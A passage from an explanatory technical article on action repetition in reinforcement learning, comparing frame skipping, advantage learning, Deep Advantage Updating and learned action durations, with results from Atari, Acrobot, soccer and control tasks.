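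Vinyals and colleagues limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds to keep the contest fair. In a smaller version of the experiment, tightening this limit a lot made the agent much weaker. Loosening it also weakened the agent, which surprised them. They suggest that with a looser limit, the agent may have spent more of its training on fine control of its units and less on learning varied strategies. The limit differs from a longer hold because it restricted how many actions the agent could take rather than how long each one lasted.

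In both games, a unit ordered to move or attack can carry on without further instructions. A slow decision rate therefore does less harm than in Pong, where the player steers the paddle directly.

### The defaults in 2025 and 2026

Skipping four frames is still the norm on Atari. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulator, offers two standard versions of each game. It recommends v5, which uses a four-frame skip and sticky actions. NoFrameskip-v4 has neither, so researchers have to add any skipping themselves. According to the documentation, sticky actions can lower scores, so researchers need to check this setting before they compare agents.

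The version number alone doesn't determine the frame skip, k. An older Farama Foundation page lists a frame skip of 5 for v5. Other software combines the settings differently; Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, for example, lists Atari defaults of k = 4 and no sticky actions.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still described a frame skip of k = 4 as common across many games. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, points out in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that results on Atari 100k, a popular test of learning from little data, are for deterministic games. Agents that do well on this test haven't had to cope with even the small delays of sticky actions.

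### When the game does not wait

An ordinary simulator pauses the game while the agent chooses an action. Carmack objects that the real world keeps going. There, an agent can act only as often as its network can produce a decision, and each action takes effect some time after the observation it was based on. Carmack reports that well-written versions of older algorithms can make 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, which is the rate at k = 4, but that some newer algorithms that need less data are orders of magnitude too slow.

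For *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. The camera takes 30 images a second and the agent picks a new action on every other image, so it makes 15 decisions a second, the same rate as k = 4 in the simulator. But Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a signal on the screen and the robot's response, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. That is about ten game frames, or two and a half holds, whereas sticky actions cause an average delay of a third of a frame.

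The agent still learned all six games, in runs of five and a half hours. When the learned policies ran on a second robot of the same design, performance dropped in every game, most of all where timing mattered. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the agent continued learning on the second robot, it improved again.

Carmack's notes also report that when researchers add a delay to the simulator, older algorithms that learn without a model of the game get gradually worse, faster in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer algorithms fail badly because they predict the game's next state as if each action took effect at once. Telling them the length of the delay restores much of their performance, though Carmack thinks this avoids the problem.

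These experiments have made delay a bigger concern, but they haven't replaced k = 4. Breakout shows why deciding more often isn't always better. With k = 4 and a fast ball, a single random move in the wrong direction often loses a life, and Carmack writes that the game benefits from a decision on every frame. But he found that agents learned it worse at 60 decisions a second, even with the discount adjusted, and he blames the small action gap.

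## Is the wider gap what makes repetition help?

The small action gap is only one possible explanation for Carmack's Breakout result, because choosing less often changes other things too. An agent that holds its actions makes fewer decisions per game, its random actions move it further, and a reward takes fewer updates to affect the estimated values of earlier decisions. Holding actions may also reduce noise in the updates of policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

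Researchers disagree about why repetition helps. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka credit the wider gap and better exploration for their results but measured neither. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues mainly credit the shorter effective horizon. Under each explanation, some other change should help about as much as holding actions fixed does.

| Explanation | Why holding would help | What should also work |
|---|---|---|
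| Wider action gap | Errors reverse fewer rankings | Widening the gap in another way |
| Fewer decisions | The effective horizon is shorter | A lower discount factor |
| Broader exploration | Random actions carry the agent further | Holding only the random actions |
| Faster spread of reward information | Each update reaches back k steps | Using several real rewards in each update |
| Lower gradient variance | Policy adjustments are less noisy | Averaging over more episodes |

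The first two are hard to tell apart. Suppose every step gives a reward of about 1 and a bad action immediately lowers it by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, values are near 100 and the action gap is 0.1. Holding each action for five steps widens the gap to 0.49 and leaves the values near 100. Lowering γ to 0.951, which is 0.99⁵, leaves the gap at 0.1 but shrinks the values to about 20. Either way, the gap grows from 0.1% of the value to 0.49%. If errors are proportional to values, the two changes help equally. They differ when a bad action lowers later rewards, because a lower discount factor also shrinks that loss.

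### Acrobot

In Acrobot, the harm from a bad action comes later. The agent has to swing the tip of a two-link pendulum above a certain height, choosing one of three torques five times a second. It gets a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds, so a bad action does harm only by delaying success.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained agents with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns the values of the actions it actually takes. They tuned the other settings for k = 1, which should favor choosing an action at every step. After 8,000 episodes, k = 3 gave the best results, and every hold length from 2 to 5 beat k = 1.

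They then tested whether lowering the discount factor, γ, would have the same effect. Without repetition, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 cut the time to finish by 11.8 steps, to 95.6. Holding each action for five steps with γ = 1 did better, and the best combination was k = 3 with γ = 0.999. In the pitted grid world, holding actions helped but lowering γ didn't.

A wider gap can't explain the gain from lowering γ. Suppose the agent is 100 steps from finishing and a bad action delays it by one step. With γ = 1, the two actions are worth −100 and −101. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about −63.4 and −63.8. The gap shrinks by almost two-thirds, and it also shrinks relative to the values. The shorter horizon must have helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing the effect of errors about the distant future.

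It's less clear why holding did even better. Lowering γ changes the agent's goal by giving later rewards less weight, whereas holding leaves the goal unchanged. Holding also changed how far reward information spread. The agent used eligibility traces, which let each update adjust the values of earlier decisions, with a weight that falls by 10% per decision. An action taken 25 steps ago gets a weight of 0.07 at k = 1, where it is 25 decisions back, but 0.59 at k = 5, where it is only five decisions back. The agent's random actions also lasted five times as long. Any of these differences, or the wider gap, could have produced the extra gain.

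In the same paper, an experiment without actions, and so without an action gap or exploration, shows how much the spread of reward information can matter. The learner watches a process move around a ring of 100 states, with a reward for leaving the last one, and estimates the value of each state. It can represent values only as a straight line, so its estimates are always somewhat wrong. When its updates relied heavily on these estimates, looking at only every k-th state reduced the error. But longer traces and a lower learning rate gave the lowest errors, with no need to adjust k.

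### Less noisy gradients

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also trained Acrobot agents with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. It makes an action more likely when the return that follows is better than expected, and less likely when it is worse. Again, k = 3 did best. REINFORCE doesn't rank actions by estimated value, but small gaps can still affect it because a smaller difference in returns is harder to detect in the noise.

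The researchers measured the noise by freezing each policy after 5,000 episodes and computing the adjustment that each of 100 further steps would have caused. The variance of these adjustments fell as k grew, most steeply around k = 3.

They couldn't explain the drop. Known upper limits on the variance grow with the square of the effective horizon and the square of the largest reward per decision. Holding shrinks the horizon but raises the largest reward per decision by the same factor, so the limits don't change. The policies also differed, because each was trained with its own k. A better policy may produce less varied returns, in which case the lower variance would be partly a result of better learning rather than its cause.

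### Soccer defence

Holding made a much larger difference in simulated soccer. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained one defender in a half-field game of two attackers against two defenders, with built-in software controlling the other players. The defender chose among marking a player, narrowing the angle to the goal, going to the ball and defending the goal. It earned a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the attackers hadn't scored and 0 if they had.

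A defender choosing actions at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes at k = 1 and in 15% at k = 128. The researchers take this as a sign that repetition helps exploration, since the defender experiences success more often. But an episode lasts only about 100 steps on average, so at k = 128 the defender usually repeats its first action for the whole episode.

After training, the defender with k = 1 was only modestly better than a random one, while the defender with k = 32 outperformed one from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup simulation league in 2010 and 2012.

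A defender with k = 32 makes only about three decisions per episode. This makes the wider gap plausible, because sticking to the wrong task for a third of an episode should matter far more than doing so for one step. But repetition also leaves far fewer decisions between the first one and the final reward. The weight in the eligibility traces fell by 20% per decision, so almost none of the final reward reaches the first decision directly over 100 decisions, while the weight is still 0.64 over three. The researchers tuned this decay rate for k = 1 as well, but an agent with longer traces would have been a useful comparison.

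### Holding only the random actions

If exploration is the main benefit, an agent shouldn't need to hold the actions it believes are best. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) tested an agent that holds only its random actions. In standard ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with small probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Their version, εz-greedy, also draws a random duration n for each random action, with probability proportional to 1/n².

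About 61% of these random actions last for one step and 6% last for ten or more. On a grid with four directions, an agent that chooses at random on every step has a 1 in 262,144 chance of repeating its first move nine times in a row. It mostly wanders near where it started, while the εz-greedy agent sometimes crosses the room.

The agent still chooses an action at every step when it isn't exploring, so this method doesn't widen the action gap or slow the learned policy's reactions. It clearly improved learning on four small tasks with rare rewards, including a 23 × 23 grid with a single reward on the far side. Dabney and colleagues then added it to R2D2 and Rainbow, two deep reinforcement learning agents, on 57 Atari games. In the table, a score of 1 is human level, and the shortfall is how far the agent falls below that level on average.

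| Agent | Exploration | Median score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Standard | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 | εz-greedy | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| R2D2 | Bonus for unfamiliar situations | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| Rainbow | ε-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow | εz-greedy | 2.30 | 0.130 |

Most of the gain came in games where rewards are hard to find. The bonus for unfamiliar situations often did better in those games but hurt performance in the others.

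Holding a random action for many steps can also waste time or end the episode. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy in a grid full of mines, or in a maze with a turn every few steps. Their results show that holding exploratory actions is useful by itself. But they didn't compare their method with agents that hold every action for longer, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of frame skipping comes from this kind of exploration.

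### Early experiments with macro-actions

Researchers began to separate exploration from learning in the 1990s. In *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997) let an agent on an empty grid either move one cell or walk in a straight line until it reached a wall. Each walk is a hold whose length depends on where the agent starts. The walks sped up learning when the goal was at the edge of the grid and slowed it when the goal was in the center.

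The long walks sped up learning partly by changing how the agent explored. With them, an agent choosing at random spent most of its time along the edges and found a goal there more often. But McGovern and colleagues judged this difference too small to explain how much faster the agent learned.

They then removed the effect of exploration by having two learners use the same random walk. One updated the values of both long walks and single moves, and the other updated only single moves. After three visits to the goal, the first had learned a route from the start. The second had learned nonzero values in only three cells, because each visit carried reward information back by one cell. In this example, the faster spread of reward information seemed to matter more than exploration.

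*Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (1998) found the same in other grids and a simulated robot task. It also found that eligibility traces brought the values to their correct level faster than macro-actions did, but that the agent with macro-actions found the best policy sooner. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly to act well, so this result is compatible with a wider gap. The macro-actions may also have happened to follow the best path.

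Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) were more skeptical in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. They used Sutton and colleagues' grid of four rooms, with options for walking to each doorway. Earlier studies had typically created such options partway through training, using experience replay, which means learning repeatedly from stored steps. Jong and colleagues gave one agent these options after 20 episodes and had another only replay its stored steps. With the same number of updates, the two agents improved equally.

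Options could also slow learning. An agent that had perfect doorway options from the beginning learned more slowly than one with only single moves. Whenever it picked an option at random, it walked back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Options helped instead when they were introduced after 20 episodes or disabled in the goal's room. When the agents started with very high value estimates, which made them try every action thoroughly, options made no difference, even if one led straight to the goal.

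These results are limited evidence about frame skipping, which removes the single moves, because Jong and colleagues mostly added options alongside them. The agent therefore still had to learn the small differences between single moves. Adding an option also doesn't widen the gap between the best choice and the next best, because an option is worth no more than its own first move followed by the best behavior. When Jong and colleagues removed the single moves everywhere except in the goal's room, the agent learned very quickly. They attribute this to the smaller problem, since the agent had choices to learn in fewer than 30 of the 104 cells.

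### Can an agent without a hierarchy do as well?

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines a similar question about deep reinforcement learning. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze or push blocks. In the hierarchical agent, an upper level picks a target position every ten steps, and a lower level controls the joints at every step to get there. Ordinary agents made almost no progress on these tasks.

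The researchers first separated two intervals that are normally the same: how many steps the upper level's training examples cover, and how long it keeps a target while collecting data. Training on more than one step at a time was crucial in two tasks, but lengthening the interval further brought no consistent benefit. Keeping targets longer during data collection tended to help in three of the four tasks. Even an agent that picked a new target at every step made some progress, so neither interval explained the whole advantage over ordinary agents.

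They then trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one, drawing 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. This agent chose joint movements at every step, so it still faced the small one-step gaps. With updates that added up three real rewards before using a value estimate, it matched the hierarchical agent in three tasks and fell slightly short in the fourth. An agent trained with the same kind of update but without the hierarchical agent's data achieved almost nothing.

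This is the strongest evidence here against the wider gap as the main reason repetition helps. Adding up several real rewards spreads information faster, but it doesn't widen the gap between actions because the agent doesn't have to hold its first action. Even so, good data and faster spread were nearly enough to produce the benefit of repetition.

Collecting good data didn't require the hierarchical agent. Nachum and colleagues built two simpler systems, which also used three-step rewards. One switched at random between an agent seeking reward and an agent walking to random targets. The other switched among five agents that all sought reward. Each system matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks, and both nearly always did better when they kept the same agent in control for several steps.

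The comparison covers hierarchies whose lower level reacts at every step, on tasks where exploration is hard, so it doesn't show that exploration matters as much in Pong, where the agent often sees points scored. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024), a theoretical analysis of tasks with rare rewards and no randomness, similarly concludes that skills help exploration more than they help an agent learn from existing experience. It also concludes that simple macro-actions can make performance worse.

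### Evidence that exploration is not enough

Exploration can't be the only benefit of repetition. Metelli and colleagues trained agents with every hold length on the same recordings, and in Lunar Lander and Cartpole, holding each action for four steps still gave much better returns than choosing at every step. These gains must have come from how the agents learned or acted. The wider gap could explain them, but so could the shorter horizon or fewer of the updates that push value estimates too high.

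*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports another case where finding rewards wasn't enough. Its method trains a controller that steers a fixed, pretrained sequence model by changing the model's internal activations. Some of the comparison methods succeeded fairly often early in training but completely failed to learn from those successes. The paper concludes that the right kind of temporally extended action helps an agent exploit its experience as well as explore. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effects of a shorter horizon or a faster spread of reward information.

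Recent overviews also leave the gap out of their main explanations. Klissarov and colleagues list the basic benefits of hierarchy as exploration, credit assignment (learning which decisions caused an outcome) and transfer to new tasks, with planning and interpretability as further benefits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares hierarchical and ordinary agents on time scale, exploration and credit assignment. A wider gap could make credit easier to assign, but neither source treats the gap as a separate effect.

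### Measuring the gap directly

None of the experiments on Acrobot, soccer, εz-greedy or hierarchies reports action gaps. Mladenov and colleagues came closer by comparing the computed values of Choc and Kale with the learned ones, but their agents that held actions also learned from different data. Ahn and colleagues measured how often value estimates put two states in the right order, but their agents never held an action.

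Researchers could test this directly by training agents with k = 1 and k = 5 on the same recordings, with the same discount per second and updates that cover the same number of real rewards. This would remove the differences in exploration and most of the difference in how fast reward information spreads. In a simulator, they could then return to the same state many times, try each action and measure its true value. Comparing the true values with the learned ones would show how wide each gap is, how large the errors are and how often the errors reverse the ranking of actions. If the wider gap explains the benefit of repetition, the agent with k = 5 should lose less reward by ranking actions wrongly, and its advantage should be largest on tasks where holding widens the gap most relative to the errors.

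An agent that holds its actions always makes fewer decisions, so even this test would not separate the effect of fewer decisions from the effect of a wider gap. Separating them requires an agent that has a wider gap but still chooses at every step.

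## Can the gap be widened without holding the action?

Changing the learning rule can widen the gap while still letting the agent choose an action at every step. Ordinary Q-learning moves an action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) proposed rules that also lower the values of worse actions.

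They start from the fact that Q\* understates how much return an agent loses by repeating a mistake. If a is a bad choice in state s, Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards, even if the agent immediately returns to s. But an agent that wrongly thinks a is best will take it again each time it returns.

### The cake example

Suppose an agent can eat cake or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and changes nothing. Eating earns 1, but half the time it leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave, worth −2(1+ε)/γ, where ε is a small positive number. The value of eating is then

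Q(cake) = 1 + γ[ ½V + ½ × (−2(1+ε)/γ) ] = γV/2 − ε

where V is the value of the starting state. The best policy never eats, so V\* is 0, eating is worth −ε and the action gap is ε. An agent that always eats gets −ε/(1−γ/2), which is almost twice as bad at γ = 0.99.

The consistent Bellman operator values an action as if the agent repeated it whenever the state stays the same. In the cake example, this changes the equation to

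Q(cake) = −ε + (γ/2) Q(cake)

so eating is now worth −ε/(1−γ/2), or −1.98ε at γ = 0.99. Abstaining is still worth 0 and is still the best choice, but the gap has nearly doubled. If ε is 0.1 and the agent's comparison of the two actions is off by 0.15, the error can reverse the ordinary ranking but not the new one.

The wider gap is again a sum of one-step gaps, ε + 0.495ε + 0.245ε + …, where each weight is the discount at that step times the chance that the agent hasn't yet reached the bad state. Holding each action for two steps would give only the first two terms, 1.495ε. The consistent operator gives the whole sum while still letting the agent stop eating at any step.

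For any state and action, the operator equals the ordinary update minus

γ P(s | s, a) [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

where P(s | s, a) is the chance that the state stays the same. If the state always changes, as it nearly always does between video game frames, the operator has no effect. It is more useful when an agent stores values on a coarse grid and takes many steps to cross one cell.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on a simulated bicycle, which the agent had to balance and ride to a goal one kilometer away. It chose an action every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride took 50,000 steps or more. The researchers stored values on a grid with ten points for each of six variables and interpolated between them. One step typically changed the bicycle's angle to the goal by less than 1/200 of a grid cell. Early policies from the ordinary rule circled the goal forever, while policies from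 the consistent rule soon reached it. With eight points per variable, only the consistent rule ever found a route to the goal. Both rules updated every grid point in each sweep, so better exploration can't explain the difference.

### Advantage learning

Advantage learning works even if states never repeat. Baird proposed it in 1999, and it differs from his earlier advantage updating. In the form that Bellemare and colleagues use, the update is

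T_AL Q(s, a) = TQ(s, a) − α[ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

where TQ is the result of the ordinary update, V(s) is the highest current value in the state, and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The action with the highest value loses nothing, and every other action loses a fraction α of its current distance from the top.

Suppose moving left is worth 10, staying put is worth 9.5, and α is 0.9. The gap is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 after one update and 1.36 after two, and it eventually settles at 5. In general, the gap ends up 1/(1−α) times its original size. Baird's original version uses a constant proportional to the time step in place of 1−α, so the widened gap stays about the same size however often the agent decides.

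When the two actions' updates are subtracted, V(s) cancels, which leaves

new difference = difference under the ordinary update + α × old difference

Holding an action adds up its gaps over successive time steps. Advantage learning adds them up over successive updates, with the older ones fading.

As with holding, the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent across updates. If they are, they partly cancel. With α = 0.9, the gap then grows tenfold and the typical error only about 2.3-fold, so the ratio of gap to error improves 4.4-fold. The gain is smaller if a low learning rate already averages out some of the noise. If the network makes the same error at every update, perhaps because it cannot distinguish two states, the error also grows tenfold and the ratio does not improve.

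Persistent advantage learning favors actions that are worth repeating:

T_PAL Q(s, a) = max{ T_AL Q(s, a), r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a) ] }

The second term is the value of taking action a now and again in the next state. Compared with the ordinary update, an action's value falls by the smaller of α times its current gap from the best action's value and γ times its expected gap in the next state. An action that will be nearly the best in the next state therefore loses little value. This encourages the agent to switch actions less often but never prevents it from switching.

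### When does the best policy survive?

Theorem 1 of Bellemare and colleagues covers any altered update T′ that meets two conditions for every set of values Q and every state and action, with a fixed α that is at least 0 and less than 1:

1. T′Q(s, a) ≤ TQ(s, a)
2. T′Q(s, a) ≥ TQ(s, a) − α[ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

The update may lower an action's value, but by no more than advantage learning does. Repeated updates then bring the highest value in each state to V\*, every worse action stays below it, and the gaps end up at least as wide as in Q\*.

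The reason is easiest to see once the values have settled and another update leaves them unchanged. By condition 1, no action's value exceeds its ordinary update, so V(s) is at most the highest TQ(s, a). Condition 2 rearranges to

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ [ V(s) − TQ(s, a) ] / (1−α)

The left side is never negative, so V(s) is also at least as high as every TQ(s, a). V(s) must therefore equal the highest of them, and V\* is the only solution to that equation. The full proof shows that V converges even if the values of worse actions never do.

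This argument assumes that every value is exactly what the update computes, which requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights between states, so lowering the value of a bad action in one state can also lower the value of a good action in a similar state and break both conditions. The ordinary update also brings any two sets of values closer together, which limits how far errors can build up, but the advantage learning update doesn't have this property.

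### The Atari results

Bellemare and colleagues tested the rules with neural networks by changing only DQN's learning rule. All their agents still held each action for four frames, so the experiments show what a new rule adds to a short hold but don't test whether it can replace the hold.

In the first experiment, the agents trained ten times per game, each time for 100 million frames with sticky actions. The researchers chose α on five games and tested it on 55 others. Across all 60 games, advantage learning did significantly better than DQN on 37 and worse on one. Persistent advantage learning did better than DQN on 35 and worse on one, and it did better than advantage learning on 16 and worse on six.

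The second experiment used DQN's original settings, with 200 million frames, three runs per game and no sticky actions. The median improvement over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for persistent advantage learning, and the mean improvements were 27.0% and 32.5%. The means are much higher because scores in some games improved enormously. The table gives the highest scores for five games, two of which, Asterix and Pong, were among the games used to choose α.

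| Game | DQN | Advantage learning | Persistent advantage learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,075 | 12,852 | 19,565 |
| Breakout | 379 | 425 | 432 |
| Chopper Command | 8,196 | 5,431 | 5,735 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,410 | 9,541 | 10,254 |

These agents decided as often as DQN and explored by the same rule, so the gains didn't come from fewer decisions or longer random actions. The results are therefore better evidence that a wider gap helps than most frame-skipping experiments are. But the new rules also changed the value estimates. On a recorded episode of Space Invaders, the estimates were lower and more realistic than DQN's, and the action gaps were much larger. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases values upward, most strongly when the actions' values are close together. A wider gap reduces this bias, so some of the improvement may come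 from more accurate values rather than fewer ranking mistakes.

### When a wider gap entrenches a mistake

Advantage learning pushes down every action except the one that currently looks best. Early in training, that action is often the wrong one. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, argue that the rule then holds back the truly best action and slows learning. Let Δⱼ be the furthest that the truly best action falls below the best-looking one in any state after j updates. They prove that after K updates the policy's loss is at most

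(2γ/(1−γ)) × [ 2γᴷV_max + α(Δ_K₋₁ + γΔ_K₋₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹Δ₀) ]

where V_max is the largest possible value. The terms containing Δ are absent from the corresponding bound for the ordinary rule. Old mistakes fade from the sum, but slowly if γ is close to 1. A larger upper limit doesn't prove a larger loss, so they also worked through an example.

The environment has eleven states in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. It chooses left or right, but 30% of the time it moves the opposite way. Each step on the right side gives a reward of 1 and each step on the left side gives −1, except at the far left end, where the reward is 3. With γ = 0.99, it is best to head left from every state, but the rewards on the right are easier to find. After ten updates, the agent still preferred to move right from seven of the eleven states.

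The ordinary rule found the best policy after 78 updates. Advantage learning with α = 0.99 needed 138, although its average action gap eventually reached 163, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary rule. The updates used an exact model of the chain, so the example shows the slower learning that came with a wider gap but not the gap's protection against noise.

Zhang and colleagues propose lowering an action's value only when it is already close to the top. Their clipped advantage learning subtracts the usual amount if

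(Q(s, a) − Q_low) / (V(s) − Q_low) ≥ c

and otherwise applies the ordinary update. Q_low is a lower limit on the values, and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. With Q_low = 0, c = 0.8 and a top value of 10, the rule pushes down only actions worth at least 8. It still meets both conditions of Theorem 1. On the chain, it found the best policy after 113 updates and reached an average gap of 15.7.

They then trained neural networks on five simplified Atari games and a helicopter game, with five runs each. On average, advantage learning improved on DQN by 20% and the clipped version by 46%. In the simplified Breakout, advantage learning scored 5% below DQN and the clipped version 92% above it. On 12 full Atari games, clipping beat advantage learning in nine, although the researchers tuned c separately for each game. A wider gap is not always better, since in the two simplified games where they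 measured action gaps, the clipped version scored highest with a gap between those of DQN and advantage learning.

The size of the gap may also matter less than how much it varies from state to state. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by van Seijen and colleagues, which found evidence that learning suffers when this variation is large.

### Learning the advantage separately

Advantage learning still uses one network to represent both the small differences between actions and the large differences between states. Advantage updating separates them. Tallec and colleagues turned Baird's method into Deep Advantage Updating, which uses one neural network for V and another for the advantage per second, A:

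Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt A(s, a)

If a bad action loses one point per second, A is −1 at any decision rate, while the difference in Q shrinks from 0.067 at 15 decisions a second to 0.0005 at 2,000.

Many pairs of V and A give the same Q, because an amount taken from V(s) can be added to δt A(s, a) for every action. To prevent this, the method subtracts the advantage network's highest output in a state from all its outputs there, so the best action always has an advantage of zero. The agent then learns as follows:

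1. It draws past steps (s, a, r, s′) from memory, where r is the reward per second.
2. For each one, it compares V(s) + δt A(s, a) with the target rδt + γ^δt V(s′).
3. It divides the difference by δt, so that the error doesn't vanish when steps are short.
4. It adjusts both networks to reduce this error, with learning rates proportional to δt.

Tallec and colleagues prove that the learning rates must shrink in exactly this proportion. If they shrink more slowly, the networks' weights can diverge in an arbitrarily short simulated time, and if they shrink faster, the weights stop changing as δt approaches zero. Dueling networks, an earlier design, also split Q into a value and an advantage, but they learn the sum in the ordinary way without rescaling it, so they don't solve the problem of short steps.

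Exploration has to change too, because the effects of random actions picked independently at each step average out as the steps get shorter, and the agent stops exploring. Tallec and colleagues used noise that drifts smoothly, staying similar for about 0.13 seconds at every decision rate. The agent adds this noise to its actions if they are continuous, such as joint torques, or to the advantages if it chooses from a list of actions. This keeps some of the exploration that a held random action provides, while the learned policy can still react at every step.

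They compared the method with DQN for discrete actions and with DDPG, a related method, for continuous ones. All the methods used the same kind of exploration noise and the same discount per second, and each result is the average of five runs of equal simulated time.

| Task | Decisions per second | Deep Advantage Updating | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 to 2,000 | Robust | Less stable at short steps |
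| Bipedal Walker | 100 to 1,000 | Robust | Varied with the step |
| Ant | 20 to 500 | Robust | Worse at short steps |
| Half-Cheetah | 20 to 500 | Not clearly robust | Worse at short steps |
| Cartpole | 100 to 2,000 | Too noisy to judge | Too noisy to judge |

Half-Cheetah, a running figure, can get stuck walking on its head or back. Tallec and colleagues suspect that this makes its value function discontinuous, which would violate an assumption of their theory. On the other tasks with a clear result, the agent learned well without long holds. Long holds are therefore not the only way to cope with small gaps, although they take less computation.

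### Why rescaling does not remove noise

Dividing by δt enlarges the noise along with the gap, as in the example from Wiltzer and colleagues. Deep Advantage Updating helps because a separate network no longer has to fit large differences between states, so its errors can be smaller, but the method doesn't make the samples less noisy. Tallec and colleagues note that in systems with continuous random noise, the variance of the updates grows as 1/δt, so going from 15 to 60 decisions a second quadruples it.

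Errors in V cause a similar problem. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) estimates the advantage per second from the change in V over a short time u, and proves an error bound that includes the error in V divided by u. When u is 0.01 seconds, an error of 0.01 in V can therefore become an error of order 1 in the advantage per second.

### Methods in 2025 and 2026

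Researchers still build on both approaches. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) adds an advantage-learning term to the update and uses two criteria to evaluate the result: whether it preserves the best policy and whether it widens the gap. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) applies advantage learning to actor-critic methods, which learn a policy alongside the values. In a limiting case, its update preserves the best policy and widens the gap.

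Small gaps remain common in deep reinforcement learning. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports an average action gap of 0.04. Its method, IB-DQN, shares value estimates between actions, which widened the gap relative to the average value in the large majority of games.

Other recent methods learn the advantage per second. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) uses the slope of this quantity with respect to the action to improve a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. It also mentions action repetition as another way to reduce noise. Yao and colleagues avoid a separate value network by learning a single function, which adds V to the product of the advantage per second and the effective horizon in seconds. With a horizon of five seconds and a loss of one point per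 second, the gap is five points at every decision rate. The estimates still get noisier as the steps get shorter.

Nguyen found that earlier methods of this kind did worse than ordinary algorithms on standard control tasks, even when the time between decisions varied, which should have favored them. Nguyen attributes this to the difficulty of learning V and the advantage together, as these methods do. Nguyen's alternative, CT-SAC, updates them in turn and combines them in one network. Over 12 runs per task, it outperformed both the earlier continuous-time methods and four widely used ordinary algorithms. In the running task, the environment varied the time between decisions from about a fifth of the usual step to three times as long, and the agent could not control it.

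## Can an agent learn how long to hold each action?

An agent can also choose how long to hold each action. In each state, it picks an action and a duration k, such as "up for 20 frames", and chooses again after k steps. Ideally, it would hold actions for a long time where little changes and choose on every frame near a pit or a moving ball.

Choosing durations makes learning harder. With 18 joystick inputs and 30 durations, the agent has 540 combinations to compare in every state. Long holds also produce little data, since 3,000 frames fit only 100 holds of 30 frames.

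Sabbioni, Al Daire and colleagues (2022) proved in *Simultaneously Updating All Persistence Values in Reinforcement Learning* that holding an action longer never raises its optimal value, just as holding every action never raises the best possible return. Any improvement in the agent's score must therefore come from better learning.

Like options added alongside single moves, a choice of durations doesn't widen the action gap by itself, because one-step holds are still available.

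### From two durations to thirty

*Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, 2016) gives DQN two durations for each joystick input, 4 frames and 20. The network has one output for each combination of input and duration, so in Seaquest it has 36 outputs instead of 18, and the agent picks the one with the highest value as usual. Both durations are useful in Seaquest, where the player has to make a long climb to the surface when oxygen runs low but dodge quickly when enemies attack at several depths.

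| Game | Always 4 frames | 4 or 20 frames | Share of long holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,450 | 10,458 | 70% |
| Space Invaders | 1,189 | 2,796 | 79% |
| Alien | 2,085 | 3,114 | 71% |

An agent that always held for 20 frames scored only 1,707 in Seaquest, so long holds alone don't explain the gain. But the researchers measured training in decisions, not frames. An agent that picks 20 frames 70% of the time averages about 15 frames per decision, so it gets nearly four times as much play as one that always holds for 4. The paper also gives only the ordinary DQN update, which discounts once per decision. If the agent used this update unchanged, training favored long holds, because a discount of 0.99 per decision would multiply the value of a state 20 frames away by 0.99 after one 20-frame hold and by 0.95 after five 4-frame holds.

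Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected a free choice of duration to be difficult to train. The same three researchers tried it a year later. Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017), in *Learning to Repeat*, introduced FiGAR, short for Fine Grained Action Repetition, which uses separate outputs for actions and durations. With 18 actions and 30 durations, it needs 48 outputs instead of 540. One decision runs as follows:

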